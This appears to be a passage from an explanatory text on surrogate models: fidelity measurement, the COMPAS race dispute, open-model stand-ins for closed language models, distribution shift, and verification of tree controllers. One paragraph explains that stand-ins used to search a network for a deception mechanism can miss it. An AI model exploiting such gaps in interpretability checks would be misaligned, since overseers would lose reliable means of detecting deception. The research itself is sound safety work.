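The engineer can raise a fidelity score without improving the tree by measuring it on easier cases. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between how complex a surrogate is, how closely it matches the original, and how much of the range of possible inputs it covers. For a fixed complexity, a surrogate that covers less of that range can match the original more closely. For example, a straight line matches a short stretch of a winding boundary better than it matches the whole boundary.

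The choice of region can also reverse what a surrogate seems to show. In one of their toy examples, a linear surrogate gave the first variable a positive weight when fitted to a wide region, but a negative weight when fitted to a smaller region around the same case. Someone who wants to understand a single prediction may accept the surrogate fitted to the smaller region. A surrogate that replaces the alarm has to cover every patient, unless the hospital sends some of them to another model or a doctor.

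### Errors too rare to show up

Some disagreements are so dangerous that even a few would be unacceptable. For example, the tree might fail to raise an alarm for a patient in respiratory failure when the opaque model would have raised one. Even if the engineer finds no such error in testing, the true rate could still be above zero.

Call the true rate p. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is conventionally the one that would produce such a result 5% of the time:

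(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a test on 1,000 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 cases without an error. If one error turns up, the engineer needs about 47,000 cases in total, with no further errors.

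These must be cases where the error could happen. If only 2% of patients have dangerously low oxygen, finding 30,000 such patients takes the records of 1.5 million. The same arithmetic applies to small groups. If the test set contains 20 patients with a rare disease and the models agree on all of them, they could still disagree on about 14% of all such patients.

Disagreements are at least easy to count, because the engineer can run both models on old records without knowing the outcomes. Made-up patients are even easier to use, but finding no disagreements among them is weak evidence about real patients unless the two groups are similar. An inspector can follow every branch of a short tree instead of sampling cases, but will find only the errors that someone thought to write down as rules.

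### The same answers from different inputs

Two models can give the same answer for every patient and still use different information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple example in which two variables always have the same value. The opaque model predicts 1 whenever the second variable is at least zero, and the surrogate predicts 1 whenever the first is at least zero. The models agree on every case, so fidelity is perfect.

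Now suppose people would accept a model that used the first variable but not one that used the second. Someone who read the surrogate would approve of the opaque model, but would reject it if they could see that it used the second variable. This is what Lakkaraju and Bastani mean when they call a surrogate with perfect fidelity potentially misleading.

Real variables rarely match perfectly, and a second theorem covers imperfect matches. Roughly, a misleading surrogate with high fidelity exists whenever a readable model can reconstruct the forbidden variables well enough from the permitted ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani built such a surrogate from the records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. Their "opaque" model was a readable set of rules, so they knew that it used race and gender. A surrogate trained on its outputs that used past jail terms and missed court dates instead of race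 and gender had 98.2% fidelity, compared with 98.9% for one that included race and gender. The scores barely differ, but law students who saw the first surrogate were far more willing to trust the underlying model.

An engineer can test for this problem by comparing the reasons behind the models' outputs as well as the outputs themselves. An online catalogue from DFKI, a German AI research centre, calls the result "internal fidelity". One method lists the variables that most affect each model's output for the same patient and counts how many appear on both lists. Another compares the changes to a patient's readings that would reverse each model's decision. Both methods depend on the tool used to find the reasons, and that tool may be unreliable.

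### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about what a model's outputs reveal concerns COMPAS, the secret re-arrest score used in US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* fits a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated them medium or high risk. The predictors were race, age, sex, past offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later re-arrested. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

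Rudin treats this regression as a surrogate for COMPAS and argues that ProPublica misread it. The regression used race, but that doesn't show COMPAS does. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a surrogate that models age badly can use race to compensate.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to show that this had happened. The published guide to COMPAS gives a formula in which age has a fixed weight. If the formula were right, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, would lie on a straight line. Instead the line was bent, with the general score falling by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

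They subtracted this age curve from the scores and trained four kinds of model to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the typical error by at most 0.014 points, from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

This reconstruction also has weaknesses, several of which Rudin and colleagues acknowledge. They could not check their assumptions against the real formula. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and their models predicted the remaining part of the score poorly. COMPAS might therefore rely on answers that reflect poverty, such as how hard a person finds it to get a job that pays above the minimum wage. Including or omitting race in a good model of COMPAS also doesn't prove whether COMPAS itself uses race.

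Their objection that ProPublica's regression assumed a straight-line effect of age also isn't quite right, because ProPublica's published table puts age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). But the bands don't solve the problem. The score falls by about 0.8 points between 25 and 45 on the reconstructed curve, and the regression treats everyone in that band as the same age. If the black defendants in the band were younger on average, some of the effect of age would appear as an effect of race.

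ProPublica defended a narrower claim. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, addressed to the company that sells COMPAS, explains that the regression was meant to test whether race was related to high scores after accounting for other factors. This claim is about the scores people receive, so it can be true whatever the formula contains. It still requires the regression to account for age properly, so the objection about age weakens it too.

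ProPublica's other main finding doesn't depend on a regression. Among defendants who were not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues don't dispute that the rates differ, but reply that a model using only age would look just as unfair by this measure, because the black defendants in the data tend to be younger. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, rejects the finding of racial bias altogether, as does *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists.

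The company later gave some support to the point about age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote its reply that the guide's formula was an informal description and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. They take this to mean that the score may depend nonlinearly on age. They also credit ProPublica with publishing its data and code, without which they could not have found the flaw. The error rates are solid evidence that COMPAS's mistakes fell unequally on black and white defendants. Neither side's model can establish whether or how COMPAS uses race, because nobody outside the company can compare the model with COMPAS's actual formula.

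### What replacement changes

If a court replaced COMPAS with a short surrogate, anyone could read which variables produced a score, so Lakkaraju and Bastani's theorem would no longer be a problem for that purpose. But their work also shows why reading the list of variables isn't enough. Their surrogate without race or gender gave the same answer as the original on 98.2% of cases, so using it would remove race from the rules but leave nearly all the decisions unchanged. The other variables would act as proxies, carrying enough information about race to reproduce its effect. To find out whether the replacement treated groups differently, a court would have to compare its decisions and mistakes across groups, as ProPublica did for COMPAS.

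If a surrogate has low fidelity for one group, that group gets unreliable explanations while the surrogate only explains the opaque model. Once the surrogate replaces the model, some people in that group get different decisions. These could be better decisions if the opaque model had been making mistakes about them, but only outcomes can show whether they are. Rare errors also become more serious after replacement, because the opaque model is no longer in use to catch a patient whom the surrogate misses.

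### Agreement between language models

Researchers who study large language models face a similar problem. They can examine the internals of an open model, whose files are public, but many widely used models are closed and return only text or a few probabilities. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can stand in for a closed one. Unlike the hospital's tree, the open model is not simple and hasn't been trained to copy the closed one, but the same ways of measuring agreement apply.

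One proposed hierarchy has four tests of how well a stand-in matches the original model. Prediction fidelity compares how strongly the two models favour one answer over another. Attribution fidelity compares how much each model's preference shifts when researchers delete part of the input. Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside the two models. Cross-level fidelity measures whether the stand-in's internals predict how the original model responds to deletions.

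The main experiment used eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The table gives the median r² across pairs of models, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship between the two models' values and 0 means no linear relationship. The mechanistic rows cover only open models.

| Test | What is compared | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
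| Prediction | Preference for "yes" over "no" | 0.72 |
| Attribution | Shift in preference after deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
| Mechanistic | Which parts of the text the model gives weight to (attention) | 0.90 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.84 |
| Mechanistic | Whether that change points towards "yes" or "no" | 0.20 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention against the other's shift in preference | 0.002 |

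Models that agreed on the answers often disagreed about which sentences mattered. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.17. Attention patterns were very similar across models but barely predicted which deletions would change an answer, so a researcher who relied on them would greatly overestimate how alike two models are.

The gap between prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity is partly statistical. Good models answer "yes" to one set of questions and "no" to another, and that alone produces a high correlation between their predictions. When the correct answer was "yes", prediction fidelity fell to 0.50 and attribution fidelity was 0.43. When it was "no", prediction fidelity was 0.41 and attribution fidelity was 0.43. On questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity. The hospital's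 fidelity score has the same weakness, because many patients are obviously well or ill, and any two reasonable models will agree on them.

A surrogate can still be useful for some inputs. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for random guessing and 63% for picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the other two-thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

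All these tests used questions with a fixed set of answers, but most uses of language models are more open-ended. The tests also needed the closed model's probabilities, so they couldn't include the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them.

### Readable stand-ins for a network's internals

Other researchers have full access to a network but can't follow its calculations. They train a more readable network to reproduce the original's internal signals, using a limited number of features that people can try to interpret. Sparse autoencoders reproduce the signals at one point in the network, while transcoders imitate a layer's calculation. Researchers can substitute either one for the corresponding part of the original network and measure how much the output changes.

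In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a small language model with such parts inserted had the same most likely next word, or piece of a word, as the original 98.7% of the time. But small errors can accumulate as more parts are replaced. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), replacing the last two layers of an image classifier with transcoders changed 2.5% of its predictions, while replacing the whole sequence of layers changed 35.2%. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) finds the same pattern for sparse autoencoders in language models, where replacements at later layers preserve the output much better. This may be partly because an error made late passes through fewer layers before the output.

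These figures measure outputs, but researchers mostly use the stand-ins to make claims about mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting difficulty the "proxy fidelity problem". Two networks can produce the same output by different internal steps, so a stand-in may lack some of the original's mechanisms or have extra ones. Researchers who search a stand-in for a mechanism that produces deception and find none would be wrong to conclude that the original is safe. They may have missed a mechanism in the stand-in, or the original may have one that the stand-in lacks. The inspector who approves the hospital's alarm after reading the tree makes the same mistake.

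Barez and colleagues suggest two approaches. The first is to prove a mathematical limit on how much the two networks' internal calculations can differ, given how well the stand-in reconstructs the original's signals. The second is to run each network on two inputs, insert an internal value from the first run into the second, and compare how the networks' outputs change. If the stand-in uses the same mechanism as the original, corresponding swaps should change both outputs in the same way. Researchers can also train a stand-in to pass this test, rather than only to reproduce the original's signals.

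## What happens when the people or conditions change?

The engineer measured the tree's 95% fidelity on past patients from one hospital. The figure may not hold for next year's patients, or for patients somewhere else. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build a model and the cases it meets in use. It can come from a new location, a new disease or a change in how staff record a measurement. (A surrogate that steers a machine can also cause a shift itself, when its mistakes take the machine into unfamiliar states.)

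Fidelity, the share of patients on whom the alarm and the tree agree, can change only if the mix of patients' readings changes, because both are fixed formulas. Accuracy can also change if the same readings come to imply a different risk, for instance because a new treatment works.

### Two inputs that stop moving together

Suppose the alarm goes off for every patient who is breathing fast, while the tree goes off for every patient on oxygen. At the hospital that supplied the records, nurses give oxygen to exactly the patients who breathe fast, so the two rules flag the same people. At a neighbouring hospital, nurses decide who gets oxygen by measuring the oxygen in each patient's blood.

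| Patients, out of 1,000 | Original hospital | Neighbouring hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing fast, on oxygen | 200 | 120 |
| Breathing fast, not on oxygen | 0 | 80 |
| Breathing normally, on oxygen | 0 | 80 |
| Breathing normally, not on oxygen | 800 | 720 |
| Tree's fidelity to the alarm | 100% | 84% |

Neither model has changed, but they disagree about 160 patients at the neighbouring hospital. The tree raises no alert for the 80 who are breathing fast but not receiving oxygen, and some of them may be in danger that nobody has noticed.

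The engineer can't detect this problem from the original hospital's records. Both tests split its patients identically, so a tree-growing algorithm has no basis for choosing between them, and fidelity would again be perfect on new patients from the same hospital. Made-up patients help only if some of them breathe fast without receiving oxygen, or receive oxygen without breathing fast. TREPAN could produce such patients because it drew each variable separately. A generator that imitates the hospital's real patients more closely would preserve the link between breathing and oxygen, so the problem would go undetected.

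### Copies tested in another state, district or county

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, measured how much fidelity readable copies of a neural network lose when they are applied to people in a different place. They used records of 31,000 defendants on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts, and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. The outcomes were whether defendants committed a new crime, whether students graduated on time and whether patients had diabetes. In each case they built the copies on records from one place and tested them on records from the other.

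Three of the methods already existed. MUSE produces a set of if-then rules for the whole network. LIME and SHAP explain one case at a time, so the researchers combined several linear models from each method and applied the nearest one to each person. The other four copies came from the researchers' method, ROPE, which trains a copy to withstand shifts. The table shows fidelity before and after the move.

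| Copy | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
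| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The existing methods lost between 12% and 23% of their starting fidelity, and the ROPE copies lost between 0% and 7%. The researchers measured starting fidelity on the same records they used to build the copies, so part of each loss may be the ordinary drop that occurs with any new cases. But in a separate test on artificial data, changing only the correlations between inputs lowered fidelity, as the oxygen example suggests.

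### Training against the worst case

An ordinary surrogate minimises its average disagreement with the opaque model on the cases at hand. ROPE minimises the largest average disagreement that any of a set of shifts could produce:

minimise over E: the maximum over δ in Δ of the average of L(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

Here B is the opaque model, E is the copy, L measures their disagreement, and δ is a change to the inputs x. The set Δ contains the changes the builder wants to guard against. In ROPE, these are changes to a few variables, each by a limited amount.

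This "min-max" objective selects the copy whose largest disagreement with the opaque model, across all shifts in Δ, is smallest. That largest disagreement is hard to calculate, so ROPE allows a different shift for every case. The resulting maximum is at least as large as the original one, so a copy that keeps it small also has little disagreement under every single shift in Δ.

In the hospital example, the opponent takes a patient who is breathing fast on oxygen and removes the oxygen. The alarm still goes off, but the tree no longer predicts it. A tree that tests breathing would still predict it, so ROPE would select that tree. Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove a more general result for numerical outputs. If the average disagreement in the harder game is at most ε, changing one variable within the allowed limit changes the two models' outputs by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.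 A copy that passes this test must therefore respond to each variable much as the original does, which ordinary fidelity doesn't require.

Protecting a surrogate against such changes usually reduces its fidelity somewhat on familiar cases, because it has to cover a wider range of inputs. On the bail data, the single ROPE logistic regression lost only 3% of its fidelity and MUSE lost 21%, but both had a fidelity of 0.59 after the change. On the health data, the same ROPE model ended slightly below LIME. The percentage losses alone would make the ROPE model look far better than it was.

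Collections of several ROPE models did best after the move in all three datasets. But anyone using a collection has to read several models and the rule that assigns each person to one of them. Even the best collection gave 23% of defendants in the new state a different risk label than the network did, so those labels would change if a court replaced the network with the collection.

### Simplified neural networks on unfamiliar inputs

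More recent work finds the same problem when the student is a neural network. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, a 2026 paper on distilled language models, reports that students fall further behind their teachers on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, partly because they pick up coincidental correlations from the examples used for distillation. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) cites a benchmark of over thirty distillation methods in which all of them lost substantial performance under shift. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025), students of a robust teacher improved overall but still did poorly on groups missing from their training data.

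Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, controlled exactly how the test data differed from the training data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the right closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets, and right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

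The researchers then simplified the part of the network that determines which earlier brackets affect the prediction. In one version they reduced its internal signals to as few as four dimensions. This version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but it often differed on new ones, where the original was still right almost every time. Someone who had studied only the simplified version would have wrongly expected the network to fail on many of the new arrangements.

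Another version let only the highest-scoring earlier bracket affect the prediction. It matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

Friedman and colleagues offer a possible reason for the first result. They chose the four dimensions using 1,000 training strings, which favours features that vary a lot in those strings, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. Such features may be enough for familiar strings, while the original model also uses finer ones that matter in harder cases. The version that did better on deep nesting didn't depend on any data. Like the four-dimensional version, an ordinary surrogate tree keeps whatever mattered most in the cases used to build it.

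The pattern also appeared in larger networks that Friedman and colleagues trained on Java programs. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The differences were largest in tasks that need precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. In the worst case, simplifying a single component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and 61% in a language not used in training. Deeper nesting in Java code did not noticeably reduce agreement, so a copy can remain faithful under some shifts but not others.

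### When the original does worse than the copy

The simplified transformer's small advantage on deep nesting suggests that a copy may disagree with the original because the original is failing, which a fidelity score can't show. Eshbaugh found a larger advantage for the copy in data on Californian house prices. He trained a neural network on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, built a linear surrogate of it, and tested both on the lowest and highest tenths as well. The table gives root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

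| Homes tested | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same for middle and high incomes, but the surrogate was clearly worse than the network for middle incomes and somewhat better for high incomes. The surrogate's error rose from 0.718 to 0.841 between the two groups, while the network's rose by nearly 80%. The network's error for high incomes varied by about 0.07 between runs, which is close to the surrogate's lead of 0.086, so that lead is less certain than the increase in the network's error.

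The results for low incomes are misleading in the opposite direction, because fidelity fell by more than half even though the surrogate was more accurate there than anywhere else. Part of the fall may come from using R² to measure fidelity. If the network predicts similar prices for most low-income homes, the surrogate has little variation to reproduce, and even small differences between the two models' predictions will lower R² a lot.

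A fidelity score from the new setting would therefore have wrongly suggested that nothing had changed for people with high incomes and that the surrogate had failed for people with low incomes. Anyone considering replacement needs to compare both models with real outcomes under the new conditions. They also need a standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on the original model, because a surrogate can be more accurate than a failing model and still be too inaccurate to use.

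### Are simple models more robust?

Whether a simple model copes with change better than a complicated one depends partly on the kind of simple model. Many people expect it to, because a complicated model can learn quirks of the place that supplied its data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, with and without a shift between the training and test data. For numerical outcomes, they held out a quarter of the range, so a model might train on cheap and mid-priced houses and then predict the prices of expensive ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two.

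On numerical outcomes, decision trees and polynomial models fell in the rankings after the shift. LASSO, a linear model that drops unhelpful variables, held up better, and the leading additive models stayed near the top. Trees are at a disadvantage in this test because each leaf predicts an average of training outcomes, so a tree can't predict a price higher than any in its training data. On yes-or-no outcomes, the methods overlapped too much for a clear ranking. The results are a reason for caution about decision trees, a common choice of surrogate, but they don't show that interpretable models are more robust than opaque ones, because Billa and colleagues included no opaque models.

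In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared their additive model, which included pairs of variables, with LightGBM, an opaque model made of many small trees. They removed a connected region of cases from each dataset, trained the models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. On average, LightGBM's R² fell by 0.25 more, but two datasets account for much of that average, and the median difference was about 0.12.

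The 22 datasets exclude 13 others on which both models did no better than predicting the average outcome, so neither type of model is safe in unfamiliar regions. Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested only missing regions, not the changed correlations that made the tree and the alarm differ in the oxygen example.

An opaque model that starts out much more accurate than a simple one can lose more accuracy when conditions change and still be the more accurate of the two. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that accuracy before a shift was correlated with accuracy after it across models and tasks.

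### Moving models between hospitals

Some of the best evidence that simple models can outperform complex ones comes from intensive care. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) moved models in both directions between a hospital in Dresden and one in Boston. The models used 28 routine measurements to predict death, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 72 hours. The six types of model were logistic regression, decision trees, two additive models, boosted trees and neural networks. The table shows the smallest and largest falls in AUC.

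| Prediction and direction | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Dresden to Boston | 0.065 (logistic regression) | 0.115 (neural network) |
| Death, Boston to Dresden | 0.061 (logistic regression) | 0.102 (neural network) |
| Long stay, Dresden to Boston | 0.008 (logistic regression) | 0.089 (neural network) |
| Long stay, Boston to Dresden | 0.150 (logistic regression) | 0.201 (boosted trees) |
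| Readmission, Dresden to Boston | 0.012 (decision tree) | 0.096 (neural network) |
| Readmission, Boston to Dresden | 0.043 (logistic regression) | 0.092 (boosted trees) |

After every move, the most accurate model was also a simple one, either logistic regression or an additive model called an explainable boosting machine. Before any move, the additive model was nearly as accurate as boosted trees. It predicted deaths in Dresden with an AUC of 0.893, compared with 0.897 for boosted trees.

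Readable models also helped explain what went wrong. In the Boston models, patients who received air with less oxygen were more likely to die, while the Dresden models showed the reverse. The difference probably comes from record-keeping, because Dresden seems to have entered 21%, the share of oxygen in ordinary air, for patients who were not on a ventilator. The oxygen value was missing for 46% of Boston patients but only 1% of Dresden patients. The effect of albumin, a protein in the blood, also reversed, although its values were similar in both hospitals. A doctor who saw these curves could question the model before anyone used it on a patient.

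But both simple and complicated models learned these reversed relationships, so the reversals don't explain why the complicated ones lost more. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that the complicated models also used subtler patterns specific to one hospital.

Other clinical evidence is mixed. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study in which boosted trees deteriorated more than logistic regression in later years and at new hospitals. In another study it describes, at a separate dialysis centre, boosted trees held up well but logistic regression overestimated the risk of death. In *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury*, boosted trees did little better than logistic regression with the same eight inputs. Another review, *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, suggests that using few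 variables and adjusting the predicted risks to local patients matter more than the type of model.

These studies tested directly trained models, so their results may not apply to surrogates. A simple surrogate of a Boston neural network could reproduce the reversed effect of oxygen. It might also leave out the subtler patterns and so be more robust than the network. To find out, researchers would have to test the opaque model, its surrogate and a directly trained model at the same new hospital and compare their predictions with outcomes there.

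A hospital may not need a model from elsewhere. Bohlen and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in Dresden, with and without 55,832 extra patients from Boston in the training data. Logistic regression did better without the Boston patients once it had about 500 local ones. The additive model needed about 1,250 local patients to do so, and boosted trees about 4,250. A hospital with a few hundred past patients whose outcomes are known can therefore test its own simple model against any surrogate it is offered.

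### Monitoring after the opaque model is off

While the alarm and the tree are both running, the hospital can count their disagreements every day without waiting to see what happens to the patients. Suppose they normally disagree about 50 of each month's 1,000 patients. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 14, so a month with 80 disagreements is a clear sign that something has changed.

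Some systems also use disagreement to correct the surrogate. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a decision tree learns from a language model that stays available. When the language model contradicts one of the tree's rules, the program splits the rule to separate the new case from the old ones. If the contradictions continue, those cases go back to the language model.

Switching off the opaque model removes this signal, so the hospital must rely more on outcomes, which take longer to show a change. If 46 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate and the tree normally misses 20% of them, it misses about nine a month. If the miss rate rose to 30%, it would miss about 14, and the difference could easily be chance. The change would be fairly clear after three months, but by then the tree would have missed about 41 patients instead of 28. For a re-arrest score that predicts two years ahead, the first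 complete results take two years.

The hospital's response to the tree also distorts the recorded outcomes. If a nurse responds to a warning and prevents a deterioration, the records show a false alarm. A single performance measure can also miss a problem. A model that underestimates everyone's risk by half can still rank patients perfectly, so *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tracks both how well models rank patients and whether predicted risks match the number of events.

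The hospital can also monitor the tree's inputs and outputs without knowing patients' outcomes. A short tree makes this easy, because staff can count how many patients reach each leaf. *ShapShift* (2026) traces a change in a model's average prediction to particular groups of patients, using the branches of a tree to define the groups. But these checks would miss the shift in the oxygen example, where only the combination of breathing and oxygen changes. Both hospitals have 200 patients breathing fast and 200 on oxygen, so each variable looks the same on its own, and the tree goes off equally often. Monitoring inputs would reveal the shift only if staff tracked breathing and oxygen together, even though the tree doesn't use breathing. Comparing the tree with the old alarm would reveal it immediately, because disagreement would rise from 0% to 16%.

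Disagreement has a blind spot too, because it stays the same if a new treatment or disease changes the risk without changing the readings.

A hospital could keep a copy of the alarm and run it on stored records every month, without showing staff the results. This may be impossible if a vendor owns the alarm and the licence has ended. The hospital would also have to keep collecting everything the alarm uses, including any blood tests that the tree made unnecessary. And the alarm becomes outdated as patients and treatments change, so a rise in disagreements between the two may eventually be due more to the alarm's errors than to the tree's.

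## Can a surrogate that controls a machine be proved safe?

A controller makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the conditions for the next. Suppose the hospital has a pump that adjusts a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug every minute. The pump's rule for choosing a dose from the latest readings is called a policy. If the policy is a neural network, the hospital could train a decision tree to imitate it and install the tree in the pump instead.

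Copying a neural network controller into a decision tree is useful because engineers can sometimes prove that a tree will never do something dangerous, which is much harder for a neural network. But copying a controller is also unusually risky. If the tree controls a patient's medication, one wrong dose can push the patient's blood pressure into a range that hardly appears in the tree's training data, and the next dose is then likely to be worse.

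### Why trees are easier to verify

A decision tree with 50 leaves divides all possible readings into 50 regions and takes one fixed action in each. To check that the pump never raises the dose when blood pressure is already high, a program tests whether the region of any leaf that raises the dose includes a high reading. Doubling the number of leaves roughly doubles the work, whereas for a neural network the work can grow exponentially with the network's size. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that checking even a single decision of a network is NP-hard.

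In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) timed checks on a decision tree and a neural network that played the Atari game Pong. Each check calculated how far the measurements of the ball and paddle could shift without changing the chosen action. For a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), the check took under three seconds on each of five game states. Reluplex, then a leading tool for checking neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

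Tools for verifying neural networks have improved since 2018. Marzari and colleagues describe the tools that check one decision at a time as mature. Checks over many steps still take a lot of computation, because they have to follow every state that the policy and the machine could reach together.

### How mistakes accumulate

The simplest way to build the tree is to record the neural policy running the machine and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that once the tree makes a mistake, it may face states unlike any in the recordings, and so make more mistakes.

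A rough calculation shows how quickly this can get worse. Suppose the tree has a probability ε of making a mistake at each of T steps, and that a mistake can ruin every step from then on. The expected number of ruined steps is then at most about

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

If ε is 0.1%, the upper bound is 20 steps in a run of 200, but in a run of 2,000 it is all 2,000 steps. Making the run ten times as long raises the bound a hundredfold. *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) credits Ross and Bagnell with the formal version of this result.

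If the tree could recover from each mistake within a few steps, the loss would grow only in proportion to T. Its training data therefore need to include the situations its own mistakes lead to and the correct actions for recovering from them.

### Imitation with corrections

The 2010 paper introduced DAgger, which collects such data by running the copy and recording what the teacher would do in each situation the copy reaches. Bastani and colleagues adapted DAgger to decision trees in a program called VIPER.

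1. Let the neural policy run the machine, usually in a simulator, and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the neural policy for its action in each recorded state, and add the states and actions to the training data.
3. Draw a training set from all the data so far, choosing a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Fit a tree to this training set.
5. Let the new tree run the machine, record the states it reaches and go back to step 2.
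6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best in tests.

Step 3 is VIPER's main addition to DAgger. It relies on the teacher's estimates of future reward, where reward is a score for how well the machine does its task. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and letting the teacher make every later decision. Let V(s) be the total if the teacher makes this decision too. The weight of a state is

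V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a

The weight is small when the patient's blood pressure is normal, because the pump can correct a slightly wrong dose a minute later, and large when the patient is close to collapse, because a wrong dose could be fatal. Bastani and colleagues call a state critical if a wrong action there loses all later reward.

The weights let the tree use its limited number of branches where they matter most. To get a perfect score at Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. Bastani and colleagues also prove that a related method's loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the copy is accurate in critical states. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, because it requires a kind of loss function that trees don't have.

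VIPER also has to let unfinished trees run the machine, which would be too dangerous with a pump attached to a patient. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) avoid this by training on a fixed set of recordings of the teacher, again giving more weight to states where the choice of action matters. They tested the method on standard control problems and financial trading. But recordings of a good teacher may contain few examples of recovering from a bad mistake.

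### 99% agreement and no reward

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to prove that ranking two policies by fidelity can put them in the wrong order. In a version with numbers, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and can take 300 steps. A side door near the left end leads to a prize of 300 points, and the right end has a prize of 299.5 points. The teacher walks 98 steps to the left and goes through the door.

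| Policy | Decisions that match the teacher's | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 99 of 100 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 100 | 299.5 |

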